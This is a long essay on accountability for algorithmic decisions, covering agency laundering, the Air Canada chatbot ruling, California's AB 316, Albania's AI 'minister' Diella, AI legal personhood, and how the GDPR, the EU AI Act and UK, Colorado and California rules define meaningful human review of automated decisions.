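The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum analysed this kind of excuse in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Nissenbaum started from the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault, and that they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four barriers to accountability that the 1996 paper described. When many people work on a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. When developers treat "bugs" as unavoidable, it is hard to show that anyone was at fault. Software companies can own a product while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service. People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, blaming it as if it were a moral actor, which hides the people who could answer for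 the harm.

Nissenbaum recognised that some people blame a computer because they are genuinely puzzled, while others do it deliberately to avoid responsibility. A caseworker who can't see why a claim scored 0.27 may sincerely think that "the system did it" is the whole explanation, but his sincerity doesn't help the claimant.

Cooper and colleagues combine this account with one from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain itself to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question, judge and perhaps punish it. Someone therefore has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. Saying "the system has determined" leaves all four questions open, but a department could settle them with a rule requiring its head of benefits to explain to the city council, every quarter, each suspension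 that a tribunal overturned.

The head of benefits can be accountable for those suspensions without having caused any of them. As Cooper and colleagues point out, people can be accountable because of their position, their money or their ability to explain what happened. This somewhat weakens Matthias's argument about a responsibility gap, since somebody can have the job of explaining and correcting an error even if nobody deserves blame for it.

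### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe agency laundering, which is harder to spot than scapegoating. An organisation can mix its own decision with a respectable process, so that people question the process instead of the organisation. Money launderers similarly mix illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business so that all of it looks clean.

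In their example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject. The chair has the power to do so but would rather not face angry colleagues, so he or she appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing. When colleagues complain, the chair says the committee decided.

By their definition, someone launders their agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
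2. They ensure that something else (a process, a person or an entity) is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. They credit it, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure how far they themselves caused what happened.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events for which they are responsible.

The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose the chair knew that any committee would vote to abolish the subject, but appointed one out of a real commitment to democratic decisions. The chair then has to explain only the delegation, and can do so honestly. A welfare department could likewise adopt a fraud model because its caseworkers were inconsistent, give that reason publicly and admit the model's known biases. The department would still have to defend its choice, but it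 wouldn't be hiding it.

Rubel and colleagues test the definition on two American cases. To help decide which teachers to fire, Houston's school district used EVAAS, a program that estimates how much each teacher has improved students' test scores. In Wisconsin, a judge referred to Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing him.

| Condition | Houston's school district | Loomis's trial court |
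|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the area | Hires, promotes and fires teachers | Sentences defendants |
| Gives something else a causal role | Uses EVAAS scores in firing decisions | Refers to the COMPAS score |
| Credits it with good qualities | Defends EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress | Implies that the score is useful and fair |
| Obscures its own role | Yes, by citing student progress when the issue is the teacher's contribution | Doubtful, since the judge also cited Loomis's conduct and history |
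| Fails to account for the result | Yes, by telling teachers they are ineffective when this may be false | No, because the judge gave reasons of his own |

The verdict on Houston is open to challenge, because the district never hid that it had adopted EVAAS, and the teachers knew whom to sue and did so. The district may simply have had a bad reason for firing people. Rubel and colleagues would answer that it kept defending the accuracy of EVAAS's measurements of students' progress, which nobody needed to dispute. Accurate measurements of students' progress can still reveal little about their teacher, and the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. Teachers also couldn't easily check their scores, because the scores depended on one another and recalculating one meant recalculating them all.

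The Wisconsin Supreme Court let Loomis's sentence stand but barred trial courts from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Trial courts must also give reasons for a sentence that are independent of the score. Rubel and colleagues concede that a judge might reach a conclusion because of the score and then find other reasons to support it, and the written judgment would look the same. But a defendant can at least appeal against the reasons in a judgment. On Rubel and colleagues' account, if the judge had written only "I agree with the COMPAS report", it would have been laundering, even after hours of careful thought.

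### When "the system got it wrong" is honest

Three press statements about the claimant's suspension all blame the software:

- "The computer made a mistake."
- "Our independently certified system assesses every claim by the same neutral criteria, and it found that this one did not qualify."
- "Version 3.2 of our model counted two spellings of one address as a house move. We didn't test for this before we introduced it in March. We have reopened 212 claims, and the head of benefits will take questions."

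Rubel and colleagues would call "the computer made a mistake" a denial of responsibility, not laundering. It is a fairly weak excuse, because any reporter can ask who bought the computer. The statement about neutral criteria is more dangerous because it gives the reporter a reason to stop asking. The statement about version 3.2 also names the software as a cause, in more detail than the others, but in it the department admits what it failed to do and tells people where to take their questions. A style guide that banned every sentence with the software as its subject would ban this one too.

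Laundering is also possible without software. Uber encouraged drivers to work when it expected high demand and therefore higher fares. If enough drivers came, the higher fares disappeared. The company's chief executive had said of such fares that "the market is setting the price," but Uber had designed both the fares and the prompts, so Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering. They don't object in the same way to Uber's reminders that a driver is close to a daily earnings goal, because the company openly described those as incentives.

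An organisation can also avoid responsibility by pointing to a person, just as it can by pointing to a market. If a department requires a caseworker's signature mainly so that it can say "a human made the final decision", it is using the caseworker as a chair uses a committee when he says that the committee decided. A manufacturer can use the responsibility gap in the same way if it cites its machine's unpredictability to avoid explaining why it sold the machine with so little testing.

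Rubel and colleagues leave open whether people can launder their agency by accident. Their definition seems to allow it. This helps claimants in practice, since they can rarely prove what a manager intended but can often show that nobody has answered their question.

### An airline and its chatbot

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before flying, and the airline refused to pay him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, held that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page (California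 Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), quoting the BBC).

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers noted that the airline hadn't explained this argument, called it a remarkable submission, and said that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case is famous for that phrase, which is Rivers's summary, although press reports often present it as the airline's own words.

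Calling the chatbot an agent wouldn't have helped Air Canada. In law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, and companies routinely answer for what their employees and other agents tell customers. To avoid responsibility, the airline would have needed the chatbot on its own website to be unconnected with the company. In this setting, treating software as an agent could make an organisation more responsible, provided that people also ask whose agent it is.

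The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the airline's argument was weak. A company with better lawyers and a more autonomous system might do better with a similar argument. California's legislators acted without waiting for such a case.

### California bars one defence

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

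The state senate's judiciary committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and its only example of one trying was Moffatt's case. The committee described the bill as clarifying existing law. A consumer group that sponsored the bill replied, in effect, that victims shouldn't have to litigate for decades to find out whether the argument works.

The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill because they feared that judges would exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The April 2025 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, did not address this concern, but the final text has a clause that protects all three kinds of evidence.

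Suppose a bank in California uses a fraud model to freeze a customer's account because of a house move that never happened. The customer loses her home and sues.

| What the bank argues | Allowed? | What the argument concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "The model did this by itself" | No | Autonomy |
| "She was already facing eviction" | Yes | Causation |
| "Nobody could have predicted this error" | Yes | Foreseeability |
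| "The vendor sold us a faulty model" | Yes | The vendor's share of the fault |
| "She ignored two requests to confirm her address" | Yes | Her own share of the fault |

The argument that the bank couldn't have predicted the error comes closest to the banned defence, "the model did it". Engineers could testify that the model learned its own rules and that no reasonable test would have revealed this error, which would present Matthias's argument as evidence. But the bank would then face questions that the banned defence would have let it avoid, such as what it tested and how many innocent customers it expected to affect. Negligence generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so the customer needn't show that the bank could have predicted this particular error.

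She still has to prove every part of her case, which may be the greater obstacle. To show that the bank was careless, she may need records that only the bank or the vendor has, much as the sub-postmasters needed the Post Office's records. The law doesn't give her those records, and unlike Colorado's rules on review, it doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision.

Shared fault can also reduce what she receives, even if the bank never claims that the model acted by itself. Suppose she lost $50,000 and the jury awards another $50,000 for distress, assigning 50 per cent of the fault to the bank, 40 per cent to the vendor and 10 per cent to her. If both companies can pay, she gets $90,000. But in California, defendants in such cases are generally jointly liable for financial losses, while each owes only its own share of the damages for distress. If the vendor is bankrupt, the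 bank owes her $45,000 for the financial loss and $25,000 for distress, so she gets $70,000.

A further limit is that the definition of AI covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. That includes a trained fraud model but probably not conventional accounting software. Horizon might therefore fall outside the definition, even though it is one of the clearest examples of the danger of blaming people for a computer's errors.

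### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI-generated minister named Diella would oversee all public procurement (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, 2025). Albania has long had a problem with corruption in public contracts, and Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW.

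The public heard about a new minister, but the decrees gave Rama an extra duty instead. The presidential decree of 12 September that reappointed him also made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* pointed out that the decree naming the other ministers didn't include Diella. The Albanian Government's own cabinet list mentions the virtual ministry only in Rama's entry, as one of his responsibilities.

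Diella's avatar addressed parliament on 18 September. The speech presented AI as helping people, not replacing them, and answered critics with the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025). DW, however, reported that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj argued that a minister of artificial intelligence "has no basis in the Constitution of Albania" (quoted in Vox News' repost of the DW article).

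Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had invented a ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that no law provided for, bypassing the constitution's safeguards for appointing ministers.

The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its statement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), begins with the principle that the use of AI cannot change who exercises public powers or who is responsible and accountable for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The judges derived this principle, which seems to favour the opposition, from the rule of law.

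The judges then considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied. They can review general rules, but these passages affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. They can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the lawmakers were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly affected by one. They can also examine whether an official is eligible for office, but Diella was not an official, whatever the decrees called it.

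In the full reasoning, published on 9 November, the majority explained this last point by describing Diella as a bodiless computer program with no legal capacity, no ability to act independently and no rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. It isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. The majority regarded it as an instrument for processing data in public tenders. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented and would have struck the passages down as unconstitutional (Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026)).

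Albania's opposition challenged Diella's appointment on the grounds that software can't be a minister. The Constitutional Court more or less agreed, which is partly why the challenge failed. Because the title of minister has no legal effect, the government can keep using it. *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the decrees remain in force.

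For a company that loses a tender, Diella's title matters less than the court's ruling that no tool can have the authority to decide. Because of that ruling, officials can't defend the result by claiming that Diella had this authority. But the company would still need to find out what the program did with its bid, and the ruling gives it no new right to that information.

The Albanian government's use of Diella clearly meets the first three conditions of agency laundering. The government is responsible for procurement, has given the program a role in it, and has called the results incorruptible. The decrees are evidence against the fourth, because they name Rama as responsible. Whether the government fails to account for its decisions will depend on how officials answer the first serious complaint about a tender. At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama said that Albania had created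 Diella partly to make the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). Although the program can't take bribes, it depends on people who can. In the same month, the news agency EFE reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging (ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026)).

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

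The Albanian judges relied on the fact that Diella isn't a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. Legislators could make AI systems legal persons. An AI system's lack of feelings doesn't rule this out, because companies are legal persons and feel nothing.

The practical argument for legal personhood is that victims could sue the system itself. If each system had its own insurance or compensation fund, the suspended claimant could seek compensation from it without proving which of the clerk, the vendor or the managers was at fault. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament had reversed its position and held that AI systems have no legal personality.

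An algorithm with legal personhood might not have enough money to compensate the people it harmed. Suppose the fraud model were a legal person with a fund of $500,000, and it wrongly suspended 400 claimants who each lost $3,000. The fund would cover about 42% of the $1.2 million they were owed, unless the department had to pay the rest. In that case, the claimants could have sued the department directly. Legislators can also require insurance without making the model a legal person, as they do for cars.

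The comparison with companies is also weaker because a company acts through directors and employees, whom courts can question, fine and sometimes imprison, while a fraud model has no such people inside it. Its developers and managers are outside it, and giving the model legal personhood might help to protect them. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, warns against developments that would let those who have profited from AI avoid liability for its harms.

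Others favour personhood because future AI systems might have interests of their own that deserve protection. But legislators could protect those interests without making the systems liable, just as cruelty laws protect dogs while owners remain liable when their dogs bite someone.

Pope Leo XIV opposes granting AI systems rights or personhood. According to Catholic World News, he told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that granting either risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions to apply them. His worry is plausible, but refusing AI systems personhood wouldn't remove the risk, since some mock jurors blamed AI systems that weren't legal persons.

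Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and the weather, which suggests that its legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature as about AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 deals specifically with AI and would declare AI systems nonsentient.

Bans on legal personhood for AI prevent a company from arguing that its software is the legal person who should pay. They don't make the company pay, because a victim still has to show that the company did something wrong. California took the opposite approach. AB 316 doesn't mention personhood, but it bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, a defence that personhood would have made more credible. A state could sensibly adopt both measures, but a claimant there would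 still have to find out what the model did to her.

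## What does the law count as meaningful human oversight?

Several laws give people extra rights when software decides alone, and a deployer can avoid the resulting duties by showing that a person was meaningfully involved. The department therefore has a reason to tell a data protection regulator that the caseworker decided to suspend the payment, even though it has a reason to tell a newspaper that the system did.

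The caseworker who approved the woman's suspension is a good test case for these laws. He is allowed to decline any suggestion, but he has ninety seconds per claim, can't open the address history, and has to write a justification only if he declines.

### Europe: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A welfare department would normally need such a law, which must contain suitable safeguards.

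Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 lets a deployer avoid the article by having anyone sign the decision. European regulators therefore issued guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). Under that guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

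In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score was produced and SCHUFA hadn't formally decided anything.

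If the caseworker approves almost every suggestion, the department draws strongly on the 0.27. SCHUFA was a separate company, whereas the department both runs the model and stops the payment, so a court might instead ask whether the caseworker's part was real. Under either approach, his signature alone wouldn't establish meaningful oversight.

A second ruling, in February 2025, involved an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator,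 which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

For the benefit claimant, a good explanation might be that if her record didn't include the last house move, she would have scored 0.20 and kept her payment. But this right to an explanation covers automated decisions under Article 22, so she may first have to show that the caseworker's review was a formality, which is hard to do from outside the department.

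Article 22 hasn't changed so far. The European Commission has proposed changes to it, including a clarification that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop these changes. The Council agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament still didn't have one a few days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

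### The AI Act asks for awareness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk uses include deciding whether people receive or lose essential public benefits, so the fraud model would probably qualify.

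Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual in legislation. It says that overseers must be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output. But the caseworker could understand automation bias and still be unable to open the address history. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify an automated system. The duty to support overseers may therefore help the claimant more than the duty to make them aware of the bias, if regulators read "support" as including time and access to files.

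No welfare department has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

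### The UK: a signature may not count

In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*). The regulator describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Deployers may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Sensitive data remain an exception, so if the fraud model used health records, the department would need either the claimants' explicit consent or a legal basis backed by a substantial public interest.

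A decision is solely automated under the new articles if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, says that a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
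- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because decisions about some people would go unchecked. Involving humans in the system's design isn't enough either. In one of the draft's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

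The benefit caseworker does well on authority and timing, since he can decline the suggestion before the payment stops. But he can't take the address history into account, and ninety seconds may be too short to assess anything. By the draft's criteria, the department has probably made a solely automated decision even though he signed it.

This helps the claimant, because she can now use the safeguards. If the caseworker had spent an hour on her file, she would have no right under these articles to an explanation or a second look, though she could still appeal under benefits law. So calling software the decision-maker helps the affected person in at least one setting. The ICO's draft does this quite freely. It describes a lettings platform that predicts who would be a risky tenant as "making a judgement about the person", and this description brings the platform within the rules.

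Human intervention after the decision has to be just as meaningful. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says deployers should give reviewers all the original data and require them to consider any new evidence from the affected person. If reviewers often change decisions, the system may be faulty. The deployer must respond within a month, or three if the request is complex, which may be too slow for someone who pays rent monthly.

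As far as the public record shows, the draft is still not final. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) had expected the final version in the summer. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, and its 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still referred to "forthcoming" guidance on automated decisions. The five criteria therefore show how the regulator reads the law, but a court could read it differently. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

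Under the parallel rules for law enforcement in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, an authority can make a solely automated decision without telling the affected person if telling them would, for instance, prejudice a criminal investigation. Somebody must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This reviewer may be the only safeguard, because a person who doesn't know about the decision can't point out a false entry.

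### Colorado: a reviewer who doesn't default to the output

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and public benefits. It covers a system whose output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision, even if a human signs the decision.

Deployers must give notice that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to tell that person in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The state's attorney general may set standards for describing the system's role. A letter saying "the system has determined" would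 probably fall short, because it doesn't mention the cut-off or the caseworker.

The affected person can then ask to correct false data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The law defines the reviewer's task in more detail than the other rules do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The law also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output".

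The benefit caseworker would fail at this review under his usual conditions, because he would see no primary evidence about the house move and have little basis for doing anything except following the score. In less obvious cases, it is hard to prove that a reviewer defaulted to the score, because the signature looks the same either way. An investigator could check whether the caseworker opened the tenancy agreement, but only if the software logs this. The law requires deployers to keep records of their compliance for three years but doesn't specifically mention such logs.

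The right to review has several limits:

- **Cost.** Deployers must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the law doesn't define. If a review costs a lender $40 and the loan would earn it $30, the lender might refuse, however badly the applicant needs the money.
- **Scores.** People can correct facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The claimant could have the house move deleted, but she would depend on the reviewer to do something about the 0.27.
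- **Enforcement.** Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, usually after giving the deployer sixty days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.
- **Fraud.** The law excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". This may take the claimant's case outside it altogether, even though public benefits are on the list of covered areas. It is also unclear whether a welfare department is a "person doing business in Colorado", as the definition of a deployer requires.

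The law does state that using an automated system is no defence for breaking other laws, a broader version of the principle in California's AB 316.

### California and the incentive to add a reviewer

California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

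Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance, explain on request how it used the technology, and usually let them opt out, though it can often offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out. The rules don't cover welfare departments. But if a private landlord employed the benefit caseworker to approve tenant rejections under the same conditions, the caseworker would have the required authority and possibly the required knowledge. He probably wouldn't meet the requirement to analyse other relevant information, so the landlord would have to meet these obligations to applicants.

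| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Independence from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as regulators read it | To change the decision | Required | All relevant data | No minimum | More than a token gesture |
| EU AI Act | To disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training | The system's capacities and limitations | "Support", but no minimum | Awareness of automation bias |
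| UK, in the draft guidance | To alter the decision | Training and qualifications | The system's logic and the relevant data | No minimum, but before the decision applies | Real influence on the outcome |
| Colorado | To approve, modify or override | Training | Primary evidence, main factors and limitations | No minimum | Must not default to the output |
| California | To make or change the decision | Knowing how to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | No minimum | Must analyse the information |

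None of the rules sets a minimum review time, although time largely determines whether a reviewer can meet the other requirements. Suppose the model makes 1,000 suggestions a week. Reviewing them for ninety seconds each takes 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Spending fifteen minutes on each, perhaps enough to read a tenancy agreement and telephone a landlord, takes 250 hours, or nearly seven full-time jobs.

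In the UK and California, and to some extent under the GDPR, a deployer with enough human involvement in its decisions avoids many duties to the people affected. This could lead a business to hire several good reviewers, in which case the rules would have worked well. But the business could also hire one reviewer and hope that nobody looks closely. The people affected often can't tell which it did. The worse the review was, the more they need their rights, but to claim those rights they have to show that the review was inadequate.

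There is some evidence that deployers claim more human review than they carry out. *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, summarises what the ICO found when it looked at recruitment in 2026. Many organisations said they fell outside the rules because they had human review, but they applied it superficially or inconsistently, and software was making decisions about applicants without their knowledge.

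Colorado's law largely avoids this incentive because adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from it. However, deployers there also gain little legal benefit from reviewing decisions carefully before they take effect. A deployer could let the model suspend everyone automatically and provide human review only to those who ask for it.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

None of these laws gives people an unconditional right to have a human decide. The GDPR comes closest, because in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. However, the exceptions are wide. UK law mostly offers human review after the decision, and Colorado does so only when it is commercially reasonable. The Johns Hopkins survey suggests that many Americans want more than these laws provide.

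Green cites opposing arguments on whether the law should provide more. Reuben Binns argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better.

Even if the benefit claimant's score had been perfectly calibrated, she would still have lost her payment because of a cut-off that managers chose and a house move that never happened. A right to a human decision wouldn't have helped her either if this caseworker had made the decision.

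### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack.

The policies suggest that meaningful oversight has three components, and Green thinks the evidence is against each:

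- **Reviewers can override the system.** They often do so badly. American judges frequently detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommends releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
- **Reviewers understand the system.** Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.
- **Reviewers don't rely on the system.** In London, police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate.

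Green also complained that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight. Colorado has since defined it, which addresses that complaint, but the definition consists largely of the same three components and so does not address the evidence against them.

Some guidance treats constant agreement with a system as a sign that the human isn't really deciding. Green objects that if managers expect many overrides, they should fix the algorithm or stop using it. The override rate is also a poor measure of oversight. Suppose 200 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and two caseworkers each override 100. If the first chooses at random, she will correct about 20 errors and create about 80, leaving about 260. If the second is right in 90 of her overrides, she will leave 120.

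Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Green thinks part of this problem would remain even if reviewers were perfect, because they would make it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't use a system at all.

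### How strong is the critique?

The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff could override many of the tool's errors. Whether an override is bad also depends on the standard used to judge it. A judge may detain someone for reasons that the risk score leaves out, although this doesn't easily explain why judges treat Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score.

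Much of the research also involves judging whether a prediction is accurate, which is difficult for people when the model predicts better than they do. But a caseworker who is bad at estimating the probability of fraud can still find out whether a claimant moved house by making a phone call and checking a tenancy agreement. Green's argument is therefore stronger against asking reviewers to second-guess scores than against having them check facts.

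The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is plausible, but it rests mainly on examples, and people can also use the rules to expose such systems. Under the UK's draft guidance, a claimant who shows that the caseworker's review wasn't meaningful gains rights that she wouldn't have had if the law ignored human involvement.

### Institutional oversight

Green doesn't propose removing reviewers and letting algorithms run alone. Instead, an agency would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. It would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system is, as Green believes police facial recognition to be. If not, the answer would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs:

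| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether to stop someone's rent money takes a lot of discretion, unlike estimating the chance of fraud. Even with a well-tested fraud model, the department would therefore have to show that caseworkers decide better with the score than without it. Green suggests running experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring the system once it is in use.

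The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. To get approval, a welfare department would have to defend its cut-off of 0.25, including the implied judgment that one missed fraud is as bad as three wrongful suspensions. Elected representatives should make that judgment, and caseworkers have no power to change it.

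Some of Green's objections also apply to the proposal. A council vote can give false comfort just as a caseworker's signature can, and a department could answer later complaints by pointing out that the public approved the model. Benefit claimants are also a minority, often an unpopular one, and a majority might accept a harsher ratio. Experiments before deployment may miss what happens in a busy office, which is partly why Green wants monitoring to continue.

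The proposal also covers the model as a whole, so it doesn't replace review of individual cases. Even if a council approved a well-tested model with a generous cut-off, a claimant whose record wrongly showed a house move would still need someone who could open her file and correct it.

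## How can review be designed so that people can disagree with the system?

A caseworker who can open the claimant's file can correct a mistake in it, but can also overturn a correct decision. A department has to count both to know whether its reviewers help.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overturns, and *F* the share of right outputs that he overturns by mistake. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

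*e*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *e*)*F*.

This is lower than *e* only when

*H*/*F* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. If he overturns 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of 8, he fixes 40 errors and adds 45, which leaves 105. If he overturns only 2 per cent of the right ones, he adds 18 errors and leaves 78. He catches 40 errors in both cases, so a manager who counted only the errors caught would see no difference.

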